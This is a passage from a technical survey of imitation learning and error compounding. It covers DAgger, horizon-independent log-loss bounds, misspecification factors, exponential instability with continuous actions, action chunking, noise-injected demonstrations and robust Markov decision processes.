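Here $\varepsilon_{\text{best}}$ is the lowest average loss that any one policy in the class achieves on the states from all the rounds. The loss must be an upper bound on the mistake rate. This version of the theorem also assumes unlimited data in each round. With a few trajectories per round, the proof needs on the order of $u^2H^2$ rounds.

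DAgger may let the expert take some of the steps during data collection, because early policies make many mistakes and reach states that later ones never see. But the data then come from a slightly different state distribution than the learner's own. If the expert takes each step with probability $\beta$, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at most $H\beta$, so $\beta$ has to fall well below $1/H$ for this bound to become negligible.

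Growth is linear only if $u$ stays small as the horizon increases. It stays small if the cost is the number of disagreements with the expert, since $u$ is then at most 1, or if the expert returns to its usual states within a few steps of any mistake. If $u$ is as large as $H$, the bound is quadratic again. DAgger can't help in the ditch example, because the only choice that matters is at the start and the expert's recordings already contain the right answer.

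The experiments in the same paper fit this account. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a policy cloned from a human driver kept falling off the track, and more demonstrations didn't help because the human laps were all much alike and rarely showed a recovery. After 15 rounds with one lap of data each, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them and so never showed how to get free. DAgger's gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where only the previously predicted letter was fed back to the model. Teacher forcing got 83.6% of characters right and DAgger 85.5%, compared with 82% for a model that read each letter on its own.

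### Maximum likelihood on whole sequences

For many years the quadratic bound seemed to show that behaviour cloning needs far more data than methods that query the expert. Foster and colleagues found that this conclusion depends on describing the learner only by its average mistake rate, and that training with the logarithmic loss gives a stronger guarantee than a low average mistake rate.

The log loss for one sequence is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole sequence, because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product. In control tasks, the product also includes the environment's transition probabilities, but these are the same for every policy, so they don't affect the comparison between policies. Minimising the log loss therefore selects the model that makes the recorded sequences most probable, which is maximum likelihood estimation with whole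 sequences as the data points.

Standard theory then limits how far the selected model can be from the truth. Suppose the class contains $M$ models, one of which is the true process, and take a wrong model whose distribution over sequences has squared Hellinger distance $D^2$ from the true one. For a random recorded sequence, let the likelihood ratio be its probability under the wrong model divided by its probability under the true one. From the definition of Hellinger distance, the square root of this ratio has expected value $1 - D^2/2$. Over $n$ independent sequences the expected product is

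$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}D^2\right)^n \le e^{-nD^2/2}.$$

The wrong model can only win if the product is at least 1. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is no larger than the expected value. With $M$ models in the class, the probability that any model at this distance or further wins is at most $M e^{-nD^2/2}$. Setting this equal to a failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $D^2$ shows that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the selected model satisfies

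$$D_H^2(\hat P, P^*) \le \frac{2\log(M/\delta)}{n},$$

where $\hat P$ and $P^*$ are the distributions of whole sequences under the model and under the true process. The horizon never enters the calculation, because each sequence counts as one data point however long it is.

For a class of one million models, a failure probability of 0.01 and 10,000 sequences, $\log(M/\delta)$ is about 18.4. The squared distance is at most about 0.0037, so the distance is at most about 0.06. As Rohatgi and colleagues point out, the distance limits how much worse the model can do than the true process on any measure of quality between 0 and 1. If the true process produces working programs 80% of the time, the model does so at least about 74% of the time, whether the programs have 50 tokens or 5,000.

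The guarantee is stronger if the expert is deterministic. Let $q$ be the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert at some point in a rollout, and let $R$ be the largest total reward a rollout can earn. The two policies visit the same states up to their first disagreement, so $q$ is the same whichever policy is in control, and the learner loses at most $Rq$ in expected reward. Sequences that contain a disagreement have probability zero under the expert, so they contribute $q$ to the squared Hellinger distance $D_H^2$, and the lost reward is at most $R D_H^2$. Foster and colleagues state the theorem with an extra factor of 4, which gives a loss of at most $0.015R$ in the example.

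The older argument also has to bound $q$, but it does so by multiplying the mistake rate per step by $H$, while maximum likelihood bounds $q$ directly. Both results are correct. In the ditch example, a learner that goes wrong at the start 10% of the time loses 10 out of 100, but minimizing log loss on 10,000 recordings would not select this learner. Every recording shows the right choice at the start, so a perfect model in the class would give the data a likelihood $0.9^{-10{,}000}$ times as high.

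Counting mistakes instead of using the log loss can also work in one special case, when every policy in the class is deterministic and one of them is the expert. The learner can then match every recorded choice, and Foster and colleagues show that its loss is also independent of the horizon. But if training stops at a small average mistake rate per step instead of reaching zero, the factor of $H$ can return. The log-loss guarantee still holds when training is imperfect, provided the remaining excess loss is small for each whole sequence. A small excess per token may not be enough, because it is multiplied by the number of tokens.

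### Small divergences still add up

It is easy to misread the horizon-independent bound as a promise that a model with a small error per token can run for any length. It contains no such promise. For a fixed model, the differences between its next-token distributions and the true ones accumulate, and KL divergence shows exactly how:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P^*, \hat P) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{P^*}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid \text{history}),\ \hat\pi(\cdot \mid \text{history})\big)\big].$$

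The histories on the right-hand side come from the true process. Each term is the model's excess log loss over the best possible predictor at one step under teacher forcing. Feedback adds no extra term, because the probability of a rollout is the product of its next-token probabilities.

Suppose each step contributes 0.0001 nats to the KL divergence between the true process and the model, for a total of 0.1 over 1,000 steps. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, or about 0.22. An event with probability 0.9 under the true process might therefore have a probability as low as 0.68 in the model's rollouts. At 20,000 steps the bound reaches 1, the maximum possible total variation, so it no longer constrains the model's probabilities.

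The true total variation distance depends on the kind of error. A predictor that emits a wrong token with probability 0.0001, where the true process never does, has a divergence of about 0.0001 per step and a total variation of 0.095 after 1,000 steps. A coin whose bias is off by 0.007 has about the same divergence per flip, but its total variation after 1,000 flips is about 0.18, so the bound of 0.22 is not very loose. Adding up a separate bound for each step would be much looser here, because Pinsker's inequality allows a total variation of up to 0.007 per step, which adds up to 7 over 1,000 steps, and total variation can't exceed 1.

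The theorem by Foster and colleagues compares training runs on sequences of different lengths. A model that learns from 10,000 sequences of 1,000 tokens sees ten times as many tokens as it would with sequences of 100. If it uses the same parameters at every step, the extra tokens can make each prediction accurate enough to offset the longer sum. For example, when a model estimates a coin's bias from $n$ sequences of $H$ flips, the expected divergence per flip is about $1/(2nH)$, so the total over $H$ flips is about $1/(2n)$, whatever $H$ is. With $n = 10{,}000$, the total is 0.00005 whether the sequences have 100 flips or 1,000. But a model trained on sequences of 100 flips and then run for 1,000 has a total of 0.0005.

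### What the horizon-independent bound requires

The guarantee depends on four conditions:

- The model class contains the true process or the expert.
- The complexity of the class, which $\log M$ measures here, doesn't grow with the horizon.
- The training data are independent whole sequences from the same process, as long as the rollouts.
- The total reward lies in a fixed range.

Rohatgi and colleagues show that the error of log-loss training can grow with the horizon again if the class doesn't contain the truth. This probably happened in the kart experiment, where the cloned policy was a linear function of a small image and was very unlikely to reproduce a human driver exactly. If so, more demonstrations would not have brought it arbitrarily close to the human's behaviour.

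The condition on complexity mostly concerns whether the steps share parameters. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so longer sequences need not mean a larger class. Suppose instead that we choose a separate predictor for each of 100 steps, each from its own million candidates. The class then has $10^{600}$ members, and the bound on the Hellinger distance in the earlier example rises from 0.06 to 0.53. For a deterministic expert, Foster and colleagues obtain the following orders of magnitude for the lost reward, where $M$ is the number of models in the shared class, or the number available at each step if nothing is shared:

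| | Shared parameters | Separate predictor for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward at most $R$ | $R \log M / n$ | $HR \log M / n$ |
| Reward up to 1 at every step, so $R = H$ | $H \log M / n$ | $H^2 \log M / n$ |

The quadratic growth remains in the bottom right corner, where no offline method can avoid it in general. This also resolves an apparent conflict in the literature. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) contrasts a 2020 result with the horizon-independent bound for policies that share weights. In the 2020 result, behaviour cloning needs on the order of $H^2$ trajectories in the worst case, while online methods need only on the order of $H$. The two results are compatible because the 2020 result covers policies that may use a different rule at every step.

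Querying the expert helps in that setting if mistakes are recoverable. A log-loss version of DAgger replaces the factor $R$ in the right-hand column with the recoverability constant $u$, so $H^2$ becomes $uH$. With shared parameters, its bound is $uH\log M/n$, which improves on $H\log M/n$ only if $u$ is well below 1. Foster and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $H/n$ for every algorithm, online or offline, in an environment with two states, two actions and two candidate policies. The bound holds even though a mistake in that environment reduces the total reward by at most 1.

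Online queries can still help a great deal in particular problems. One construction has only two steps. The expert behaves randomly at step one, in a pattern that takes many examples to learn, while the right correction at step two is easy to learn. An offline learner has to copy the complicated pattern, but a learner with queries can ignore it and learn the correction in a handful of episodes. The example is contrived, as its authors say, but the advantage does not depend on the length of the sequence.

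A finite class of a million models is a simplification. For models that choose tokens by a weighted sum of $d$ fixed features, the squared Hellinger distance is of order $d/n$, up to logarithmic factors, where $n$ is the number of training sequences. Taken literally, such a bound is uninformative when a model has more parameters than training sequences, as many neural networks do. It shows that long sequences add no difficulty under the stated conditions, but it doesn't explain why large networks learn from the amount of data they have.

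### Experts that act at random or make errors

Language has many acceptable continuations, so the deterministic case describes it poorly. The bound on Hellinger distance holds unchanged for stochastic experts, but the step from distance to lost reward is different because a single surprising choice no longer proves that a model is wrong. Telling whether a choice has a probability of 50% or 51% takes on the order of 10,000 examples.

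For a stochastic expert, the main term in the bound on lost reward is

$$\sqrt{6\,\sigma^2 D_H^2(\hat P, P^*)},$$

where $\sigma^2$ adds up, over all steps, the average squared effect of the expert's random choice on its expected total reward. A smaller term, proportional to $D_H^2$ up to logarithms, comes on top. If the expert is deterministic, $\sigma^2$ is zero and essentially the earlier bound remains. In general, $\sigma^2$ is at most the variance of the total reward, and so at most $R^2$. For a reward between 0 and 1, such as whether a proof is correct, the guarantee is therefore still independent of the horizon.

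However, it improves more slowly with data, because the lost reward falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$. In the example with a million models, the limits at 10,000 sequences were 0.015 for a deterministic expert and 0.06 for any measure of quality between 0 and 1. With a million sequences, they become 0.00015 and 0.006.

When every step can earn a reward of up to 1, the difference is larger. To keep the total loss below a fixed amount, the number of sequences has to grow in proportion to $H$ for a deterministic expert but $H^2$ for a stochastic one. Foster and colleagues prove that online queries can't avoid the quadratic growth in general. Linear growth is possible if no single choice changes the expected total reward by more than a fixed amount in either direction. This is a stricter form of recoverability, since it also limits how much an alternative can improve on the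 expert's choice.

An expert's randomness may also consist of errors the learner should not copy, such as typos or mistakes in a teacher model's reasoning. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models such an expert as following a good policy $\pi^*$ with probability $1 - \eta$ at each step and a noise policy otherwise. Maximum likelihood still brings the learner close to this noisy expert. The question is how much data the learner needs to match the reward of $\pi^*$.

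A learner that has only recordings needs a number of sequences that grows exponentially with the horizon $H$, roughly as $(1 - \eta)^{-H}$, once $\eta$ exceeds about $1/H$. This holds even if the learner knows $\eta$ and the noise policy exactly and the class contains the clean expert. The intuition is that if one wrong action ends all useful behaviour, as in the ditch example, a recording shows the last steps of the clean policy only if no earlier step went wrong. With $\eta = 0.05$, only about 59 of 10,000 recordings have no corrupted step at $H = 100$, and almost certainly none would at $H = 400$.

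A learner that can query the noisy expert avoids the exponential dependence. It reaches the late states by following its own policy, which need not contain the noise, and queries the expert there. Sriraman and colleagues prove that on the order of $H^2\log M$ rounds are enough for a fixed accuracy and noise level, and that this is within a factor of $H$ of the best possible. For long sequences, clean demonstrations therefore matter as much as the other four conditions if the aim is to match what the expert was trying to do.

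### Experiments with growing horizons

To test the horizon-independent bound, Foster and colleagues trained policies on recordings of an expert and varied the length of the task. Each expert was a neural network, and the imitator had the same architecture but started from fresh random weights, so the policy class was certain to contain the expert. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's average was at most 1 at every horizon.

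In two of the tasks, the lost reward for a given number of recordings didn't grow as the horizon increased from 50 to 500 steps. It stayed about the same in Walker2d, where a simulated two-legged figure has to walk to the right, and fell slightly in the Atari game BeamRider, where the player shoots at approaching enemies. This is probably because longer recordings contain more examples of the same skill, as Foster and colleagues conjecture. Walker2d has continuous actions, for which imitation can fail in ways that the discrete theory doesn't cover, but no such failure appeared here.

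In the language task, by contrast, the lost reward rose with $H$ when the number of training sequences was fixed. A small, six-layer GPT-2-style transformer was given the start of a string of brackets and had to complete it in exactly $H$ more symbols, closing three kinds of bracket in the right order. It scored 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise. The lost reward also rose with $H$ in a simple driving task with obstacles, but only slightly.

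Foster and colleagues attribute the rise to complexity. A longer bracket string may have more brackets open at once, so the expert has to be a more complicated function, and the condition that complexity stays fixed no longer holds. As a rough measure of complexity, they multiplied the norms of the expert's weight matrices. The logarithm of this product grew considerably with $H$ for brackets and much less for driving, in line with the losses. The explanation is plausible, but horizon and complexity increased together, so the experiment can't rule out that longer strings were harder for some other reason.

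During one Walker2d training run with 500 recordings of 500 steps each, both the log loss on held-out data and an estimate of the Hellinger distance between whole trajectories closely tracked the reward. Training with squared error instead gave similar final performance, but the held-out loss predicted reward less well, and some policies with nearly the same loss earned quite different rewards. The Hellinger distance still predicted reward well.

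## Where small average error stops giving protection

The log-loss bound keeps a learned model close to the true process at any horizon, but only if the model class contains that process. If the class contains only a good approximation, training may select a model that is worse than the best one available by a factor of order $H$. The bound also measures error by differences in probability, which doesn't work for a predictor that has to match an exact number, such as a steering angle. In that case errors can grow exponentially, even if the system is stable on its own and under the expert's control.

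### The approximation factor

Misspecification is common. A language model of limited size can't reproduce the distribution of all text on the internet, and a small student model can't copy a large teacher exactly. A robot's policy may receive only the current camera image, while the human who demonstrated the task also remembered what happened earlier. The model class may still contain a model close to the truth, and training should find it.

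Rohatgi and colleagues measure how far training falls short of this with an approximation factor $C$. A learning method has factor $C$ if, with high probability, the model it selects satisfies

$$D_H^2(\hat P, P^*) \le C \cdot \min_{\pi \in \Pi} D_H^2(P^\pi, P^*) + \text{(sampling error)},$$

where $\Pi$ is the model class, $P^\pi$ is the distribution of whole sequences under model $\pi$, and the sampling error shrinks to zero as the number of training sequences grows. With $C = 1$ and enough data, the selected model is as close to the truth as any in the class. If the class contains the truth, the minimum is zero and $C$ makes no difference.

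Suppose the best model has a squared Hellinger distance of 0.0001 from the true process and $H = 1{,}000$. Its distance is 0.01, so its success rate on any task is at most one percentage point below the true process's. A method with $C = H$ may select a model with a squared distance of 0.1, which is a distance of about 0.32. If the true process writes working programs 80% of the time, the best model does so at least 79% of the time, but the selected model is guaranteed to do so only 48% of the time, and more data cannot improve that guarantee.

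### How log loss rejects the better model

A simplified version of an example by Rohatgi and colleagues shows how this happens. One prompt in 20,000 is rare and the rest are ordinary. The correct answer is a thousand a's for an ordinary prompt and a thousand b's for a rare one. The class contains two models:

- Model A is perfect on ordinary prompts. On rare prompts, it gives each correct token a probability of only 1/8, so it practically always gets the sequence wrong.
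- Model B is perfect on rare prompts. On ordinary prompts, it gets the first token wrong with probability 0.09 and the rest right.

Model A fails on one sequence in 20,000, and Model B fails on nearly one in eleven. Their squared Hellinger distances are 0.0001 and 0.092, respectively. Yet B has the lower average log loss, at 0.094 compared with 0.104 for A. This is because A incurs a loss of $\log 8 \approx 2.08$ for each of the 1,000 tokens on a rare prompt, which averages 0.104 over all prompts.

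The two measures disagree because log loss adds a penalty for every token, even though a failed sequence counts as only one failure. A's loss on one bad sequence is 2,079 nats, while no sequence can contribute more than 2 to the squared Hellinger distance before weighting by its prompt's frequency. Both measures are averages over the true process, so a larger training set only makes the choice of B more certain.

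The factor has no upper limit if models can give correct tokens arbitrarily small probabilities. If A's probability for each correct token on rare prompts drops from one in eight to one in two million, its distance from the truth hardly changes, but its average log loss rises to 0.73. A model that gets half of all ordinary prompts wrong can then have a lower loss than A. If A assigns zero probability to a correct token, its loss is infinite if that token appears even once in the data.

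A limit on the probabilities therefore limits the factor. Suppose the true process never gives a token more than $W$ times the probability any model in the class gives it ($W = 8$ in the example). Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the factor for log loss is then of order $H \log W$ for a fixed chance of failure, and that this is the best possible bound. In outline, a step's expected excess log loss is at most about $\log W$ times its squared Hellinger distance. That squared distance is at most a constant times the one for the whole sequence, so summing over the $H$ steps gives the bound.

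Small training sets create another problem. A set of 1,000 sequences has only a 5% chance of containing a rare prompt, but if it does, A's average loss is at least 2.08. Training on that set would then select even a model that fails on 87% of ordinary prompts over A. Rohatgi and colleagues reduce this risk by training a model on each of several parts of the data, then using the remaining data to choose among the models with a more robust criterion.

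### Capping the cost of a sequence

That criterion is the $\rho$-estimator, a method from statistics that can achieve a constant approximation factor when applied to the whole class. It compares models in pairs. If $r$ is the probability of a recorded sequence under one model divided by its probability under a rival, the first model's penalty is

$$\tau(r) = \frac{1 - \sqrt{r}}{1 + \sqrt{r}},$$

which always lies between $-1$ and $1$. The method adds up these penalties over the data and selects the model whose worst total against any rival is lowest. In the example, the rare prompts add an average of 0.00005 to A's penalty against B, while the ordinary prompts subtract about 0.024, so the method selects A.

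The constant in the proof is 68, so a best squared distance of 0.0001 gives a bound of 0.0068, plus sampling error, at any horizon. The data therefore contain the information needed to avoid the factor of $H$. Extracting it requires comparing every pair of models, which is feasible for a handful of candidates but not for all possible weights of a neural network.

A simpler method is possible when the true process's probabilities are available, as they can be in distillation, where the true process is a teacher model. The method averages the student's probability for a whole sequence with the teacher's before taking the logarithm. The average is at least half the teacher's probability, so the resulting log loss on any sequence exceeds the teacher's by at most $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. This also gives a constant factor, but Rohatgi and colleagues don't expect the objective to be efficient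 to optimise in general. Mixing in a little of the teacher's probability at each token is more practical. It removes the dependence on $W$ but leaves a factor of about $H$, since each token still adds its own penalty.

### The next-token barrier

No objective that adds up a separate loss for each token can guarantee a factor below order $H$. Rohatgi and colleagues prove this for every method that chooses the predictor for step $h$ from the true process up to step $h$ and its own earlier choices. The limit arises because the method must choose each predictor without accounting for later steps, and it holds even when the true process is known exactly, with no sampling error. The theorem also covers some, but not all, methods that query the expert.

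The theorem has two limitations. It concerns classes with a separate predictor for each step, while a transformer uses the same weights throughout. The best model in the construction also has a squared distance of only $2^{-H}$ from the truth, and at $H = 1{,}000$, even a thousand times that distance is far too small to matter. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee with a smaller factor, but it doesn't establish that every token-wise loss causes noticeable harm. The example with models A and B does establish such harm for ordinary log loss.

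Other methods face a computational obstacle. Rohatgi and colleagues study models that choose each token by a weighted sum of fixed features, for which log loss can be minimised efficiently. They show that if a standard cryptographic problem, learning parity with noise, has no efficient solution, then no efficient algorithm can achieve a constant approximation factor for these models, or even one that grows like $\log H$. Each example in that problem is a random string of bits with a label for whether the number of ones in certain secret positions is odd or even. Some labels are wrong, and the task is to distinguish this data from data with random labels.

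The result does not rule out a factor such as $\sqrt{H}$. Rohatgi and colleagues give partial evidence that improvement is possible. Their algorithm, for sequences of two kinds of token, learns the distribution of $K$ tokens at a time, so errors add up over $H/K$ blocks instead of $H$ tokens and the factor falls to order $H/K$. The running time is polynomial for any fixed $K$ but rises steeply with $K$. With $K = 10$ and $H = 1{,}000$, the factor is of order 100, but the algorithm is far from practical.

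It is uncertain how much of this applies to large language models. All these guarantees require some model in the class to be very close to the truth over whole sequences. If the best squared distance is 0.1, even the constant-factor bound is 6.8, which exceeds the largest possible value of 2. Small differences at each token can easily add up to that much distance, as they did for the two coins. Rohatgi and colleagues themselves question whether this notion of misspecification is meaningful for pretraining on text.

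### Continuous outputs and total variation

Suppose an expert steers by exactly 0.5 in a certain situation and the learner steers by 0.500001. The outcome "exactly 0.5" has probability 1 under the expert and 0 under the learner, so the total variation distance between their action distributions is 1. The distance would be the same if the learner made a much larger error, such as steering into a wall. The argument for discrete choices bounds the probability that the learner ever disagrees with the expert, but here that probability is 1 from the first step.

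*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that more data does not solve this for functions on the interval from 0 to 1 with Lipschitz constant at most 1. From $n$ exact examples, a learner can get the average error down to about $1/n$, but in the worst case it still has probability 1 of missing the exact value at a new input, however large $n$ is. Rounding actions to a grid makes exact agreement possible, but it introduces an error that the system may amplify. The earlier guarantee for noisy simulations avoided the problem because the real and simulated processes added the same Gaussian noise, which makes the distributions of nearby outputs overlap, whereas a deterministic expert adds no noise.

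A guarantee therefore has to rely on stability. Let the system follow $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)$, where $x_t$ is the state and $u_t$ is the action. Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong form of incremental stability, in which the effect of any change to a state or action is at most $C$ times its size and then shrinks by a factor $\rho < 1$ at each step. If the system has this property under the learned policy, and the policy has Lipschitz constant $L$, then the extra cost of a rollout is at most

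$$\frac{C}{1 - \rho}\,(2 + L)$$

times the learner's total error on the expert's states, for any cost that changes no faster than the states and actions do. With $C = 1$, $\rho = 0.9$ and $L = 1$, the multiplier is 30, whatever the horizon.

The condition applies to the system under the learned policy. The system may be unstable under a policy that copies the expert almost perfectly, even if it is stable on its own and under the expert's control.

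### Two systems with the same recordings

To show this, Simchowitz and colleagues construct two systems that look identical in the expert's recordings. The state consists of two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and the action adds $u$ to the next $x$ and $v$ to the next $y$. For one choice of their parameter, the systems and their experts are:

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next $x$ | $1.2x + 0.3y + u$ | $-0.95x + 0.3y + u$ |
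| Next $y$ | $-0.3x + 0.6y + v$ | $0.6y + v$ |
| Expert's $u$ | $-1.2x - 0.3y$ | $0.95x - 0.3y$ |
| Expert's $v$ | $0.3x$ | $0$ |

Without control, both systems return to zero. In system 1, $x$ would grow by 20% per step on its own, but its interaction with $y$ brings it back to zero. Under its own expert, each system sets $x$ to zero in one step and multiplies $y$ by 0.6.

Suppose every recording starts with $x = 0$. Then $x$ stays at zero, and both experts choose $u = -0.3y$ and $v = 0$. We can't tell from the recordings which system produced them or how its expert would respond if $x$ were not zero.

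An imitator that matches the recordings and is linear in the state must use $u = ax - 0.3y$ for some number $a$ that the data do not determine. The term $-0.3y$ cancels the influence of $y$ on $x$, and that influence had kept system 1 stable. The next $x$ is now $(1.2 + a)x$ in system 1 and $(a - 0.95)x$ in system 2. It shrinks in system 1 only if $a$ is between $-2.2$ and $-0.2$, and in system 2 only if $a$ is between $-0.05$ and $1.95$, so no value of $a$ makes it shrink in both. The best compromise, $a = -0.125$, still makes $x$ grow in size by 7.5% per step in both systems. An error of one millionth then reaches about 1 after 191 steps.

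For the error to grow, $x$ must first move away from zero. In the full construction, half of the rollouts start in another region, where the expert's first action brings the state exactly to zero. That action is a complicated function of the state, and the learner can only approximate it. The learner's first action therefore leaves a small error in $x$, which then grows.

### Exponential lower bounds

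This construction leads to a general lower bound for imitators with simple policies. A simple policy chooses its action from the current state alone, its average action is a smooth function of the state, and any noise it adds has the same distribution in every state. Because a smooth function is nearly linear close to zero, the policy behaves there as if it had a single value of $a$. The noise doesn't help, because two runs that receive the same noise still move apart as fast as they would without it.

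Let $\varepsilon_n$ be the size of error that a good learner can achieve on the expert's own states after $n$ recordings. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that for any method that produces a simple policy, there is a system on which the extra cost is at least a constant times

$$\min\{1.05^H \varepsilon_n,\ c\},$$

where $c$ depends on how smooth the policy is. Every system in the family is stable, both on its own and with its expert. The constructions include one with $\varepsilon_n = 1/n$, for which each additional 100 steps multiplies the number of recordings needed by about 130. The large errors occur with at least a fixed probability, so rare disasters don't account for the result.

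The bound applies whatever the learner's training method, including behaviour cloning and offline reinforcement learning with a known cost function, as long as the learner cannot experiment with the system. A learner could avoid the instability by doing nothing, but it would then fail to copy the expert's response to $y$ and incur a fixed penalty. If the learner knew the dynamics, it could consider only policies that keep the system stable, and errors would not compound.

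If the system is unstable without control, the lower bound on error no longer depends on restricting learners to simple policies. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a lower bound proportional to $\min\{2^H\varepsilon_n, 1\}$ for every learner that has only the expert's recordings, even if its policy is random, abrupt or dependent on the whole history. At this rate, an error of one millionth grows to 1 after 20 steps. The theorem requires the state to have at least $8\log(2H)$ dimensions, which is 30 for 20 steps and 61 for 1,000. In very few dimensions, a policy can avoid this growth by trying out different corrections.

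These are worst-case results, so they're compatible with the Walker2d experiment by Foster and colleagues, in which the lost reward did not grow with the horizon. To see whether trained networks fail as predicted, Simchowitz and colleagues simulated their stable construction. A network trained on squared error had rapidly growing rollout errors, and during training its rollout cost rose while its validation loss fell. Random actions caused larger errors at first, but the errors did not accumulate, and random actions did better than every learned policy over the full rollout. The system was designed to be difficult, so the experiment shows that the failure is possible, but not how common it is.

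### Policies that hedge between systems

A one-dimensional example shows why a more complicated policy can help even if the expert's behaviour is simple. Let the next state be $\xi\rho x + u$, where $x$ is the current state, $u$ is the policy's action, $\rho = 1.1$, and the sign $\xi$ is $+1$ or $-1$, but the policy doesn't know which. A linear policy $u = kx$ multiplies the state by $k + 1.1$ or $k - 1.1$, and at least one of these has absolute value 1.1 or more.

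A policy that alternates between $u = -1.1x$ and $u = 1.1x$ brings the state to zero within two steps, whichever sign is correct, though the error can first grow by a factor of up to 2.2. A policy with memory can infer the sign from the system's first response and then apply the right correction.

A policy that chooses between the same two actions at random also usually succeeds. At each step, it has an even chance of setting the state to zero permanently, and otherwise it multiplies the state's magnitude by 2.2. Suppose the initial error is one millionth and the cost of a step cannot exceed 1. The error becomes large only after about 17 wrong choices in a row, so the expected cost of any step is at most about five millionths. The best linear policy would reach an error of 1 after 145 steps. Simchowitz and colleagues call the random strategy "Benevolent Gambler's Ruin", after the gambler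 who keeps betting everything and almost certainly ends up with nothing.

Some compounding remains. For a broad class of random policies with smooth averages, which includes most mixtures of Gaussians, the error provably still grows exponentially at first. It may level off at about $\varepsilon_n^{q}$, for some $q$ below 1, which is larger than $\varepsilon_n$ when $\varepsilon_n$ is small. This result uses a cost measure that gives extra weight to large losses.

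The theory may help explain the success of diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting value. The usual argument for them is that human demonstrators solve the same task in different ways, so a policy needs to represent several distinct choices. In the simulation, however, the expert always acted the same way, and a diffusion policy still had smaller rollout errors than the network trained on squared error. The experiment doesn't establish that the diffusion policy succeeded by hedging as in the one-dimensional example.

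### Action chunking

Many robot policies predict a sequence of actions, called a chunk, and carry out all of it before using a new observation. In the same simulation, diffusion policies with chunks of four or eight actions did better than one that chose a single action at a time, and their errors did not grow exponentially. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that sufficiently long chunks prevent exponential compounding when the system is stable on its own. This requires no change to the expert's data.

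A system might multiply a deviation from the expert's path by 0.9 at each step if left alone. An imitator that has learned the wrong response might add the full deviation instead of correcting it. If it does this at every step, the deviation grows by a factor of 1.9 each time. If it does this only in the first action of each eight-step chunk, the deviation grows to 1.9 times its size and then shrinks for seven steps, to 0.91 times the original. Errors then fade from one chunk to the next, although the imitator still responds wrongly.

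The lower bound for stable systems does not cover chunked policies, because most of their actions depend on an earlier state instead of the current one. In an unstable system, chunking may do harm. If the system multiplies a deviation by 1.1 at each step, eight steps without feedback more than double it.

Many robots provide the necessary stability. The learned policy often outputs a target position, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm towards it. The policy therefore controls the arm and its controller together, and these form a stable system. People usually justify chunking on other grounds, such as the need to plan ahead or information missing from a single observation. Zhang and colleagues find that chunking also helps when the policy observes the full state.

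### Demonstrations that include disturbances

The two-system example depends on recordings in which $x$ is always zero. If $x$ had varied, the learner could have seen how the expert responds to it. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose the expert keeps the system stable, both policies are smooth and deterministic, and the expert's states after the first have a smooth probability density that spreads out in every direction. Then, if the imitation error is small enough, the extra cost in a rollout grows at most linearly with the horizon. This holds for ordinary behaviour cloning, even if the system is unstable without control. A smooth policy that matches the expert throughout a region must also match how the expert's action changes between neighbouring states, and those changes keep the system stable.

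Skilled experts rarely produce such data, because they correct deviations before they become visible. Zhang and colleagues therefore analyse the common practice of adding random noise to the expert's actions during some recordings. The noise pushes the system off its usual path, so the recordings show how the expert brings it back. For the driver who always stays in the middle of the lane, this means disturbing the steering wheel slightly and recording the corrections.

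Adding noise to the expert's actions during recording provably prevents errors from compounding exponentially, even in systems that are unstable without control, as long as the expert keeps them stable. The lower bound for unstable systems doesn't apply because it assumes recordings made without such noise. The noise need not reach every possible state. It enters the system through actions, as the learner's mistakes do, so it covers the directions in which those mistakes can push the system.

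Unlike DAgger, the method doesn't need to query the expert in repeated rounds. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, large enough noise improved performance about as much as more elaborate methods with several rounds. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger and DART, a method that adapts the noise between rounds, sometimes did worse than plain noise. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to poor rollouts by the partly trained policies and to shaping the noise too aggressively. Disturbing the expert carries little risk in a simulator, but with a real car or surgical robot, noise large enough for the policy to learn recovery may also be large enough to cause an accident.

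## Preparing for distribution shift: sets of distributions and training on the model's own outputs

Disturbing an expert during recording widens the range of data a learner sees, but two other methods prepare for unfamiliar inputs more generally. A designer can state a set of distributions that might occur and choose the policy with the best worst-case result over that set. This method gives a proof, but the set is often much larger than the range of shifts that pose a real danger. Alternatively, the designer can run the model, collect the inputs it produces for itself, and train on them. This targets the shift that the model actually causes, but its success has to be measured and rarely comes with a bound.

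### Robust Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process has states, actions, a reward at each step, and transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. An agent that plans with a learned dynamics model takes these probabilities from the model, so they are somewhat wrong. A robust Markov decision process replaces the single transition function with an ambiguity set $\mathcal{P}$ and scores a policy $\pi$ by its worst case,

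$$\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_{P,\pi}[\text{total reward}].$$

If the true transition function is in $\mathcal{P}$, this score is a lower bound on the real expected reward at any horizon.

For an arbitrary set, both scoring a policy and improving it are intractable, as *The Geometry of Robust Value Functions* (2022) notes. Two papers from 2005, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui, avoided the difficulty by assuming rectangularity. Under this assumption, the ambiguity set is a product of separate sets $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$, one for each state $s$ and action $a$. An imagined adversary, usually called nature, picks the worst distribution for each pair, and no choice restricts any other. Let $V_t(s)$ be the best guaranteed reward from state $s$ with $t$ steps left. Then

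$$V_t(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p}\big[r(s, a, s') + V_{t-1}(s')\big],$$

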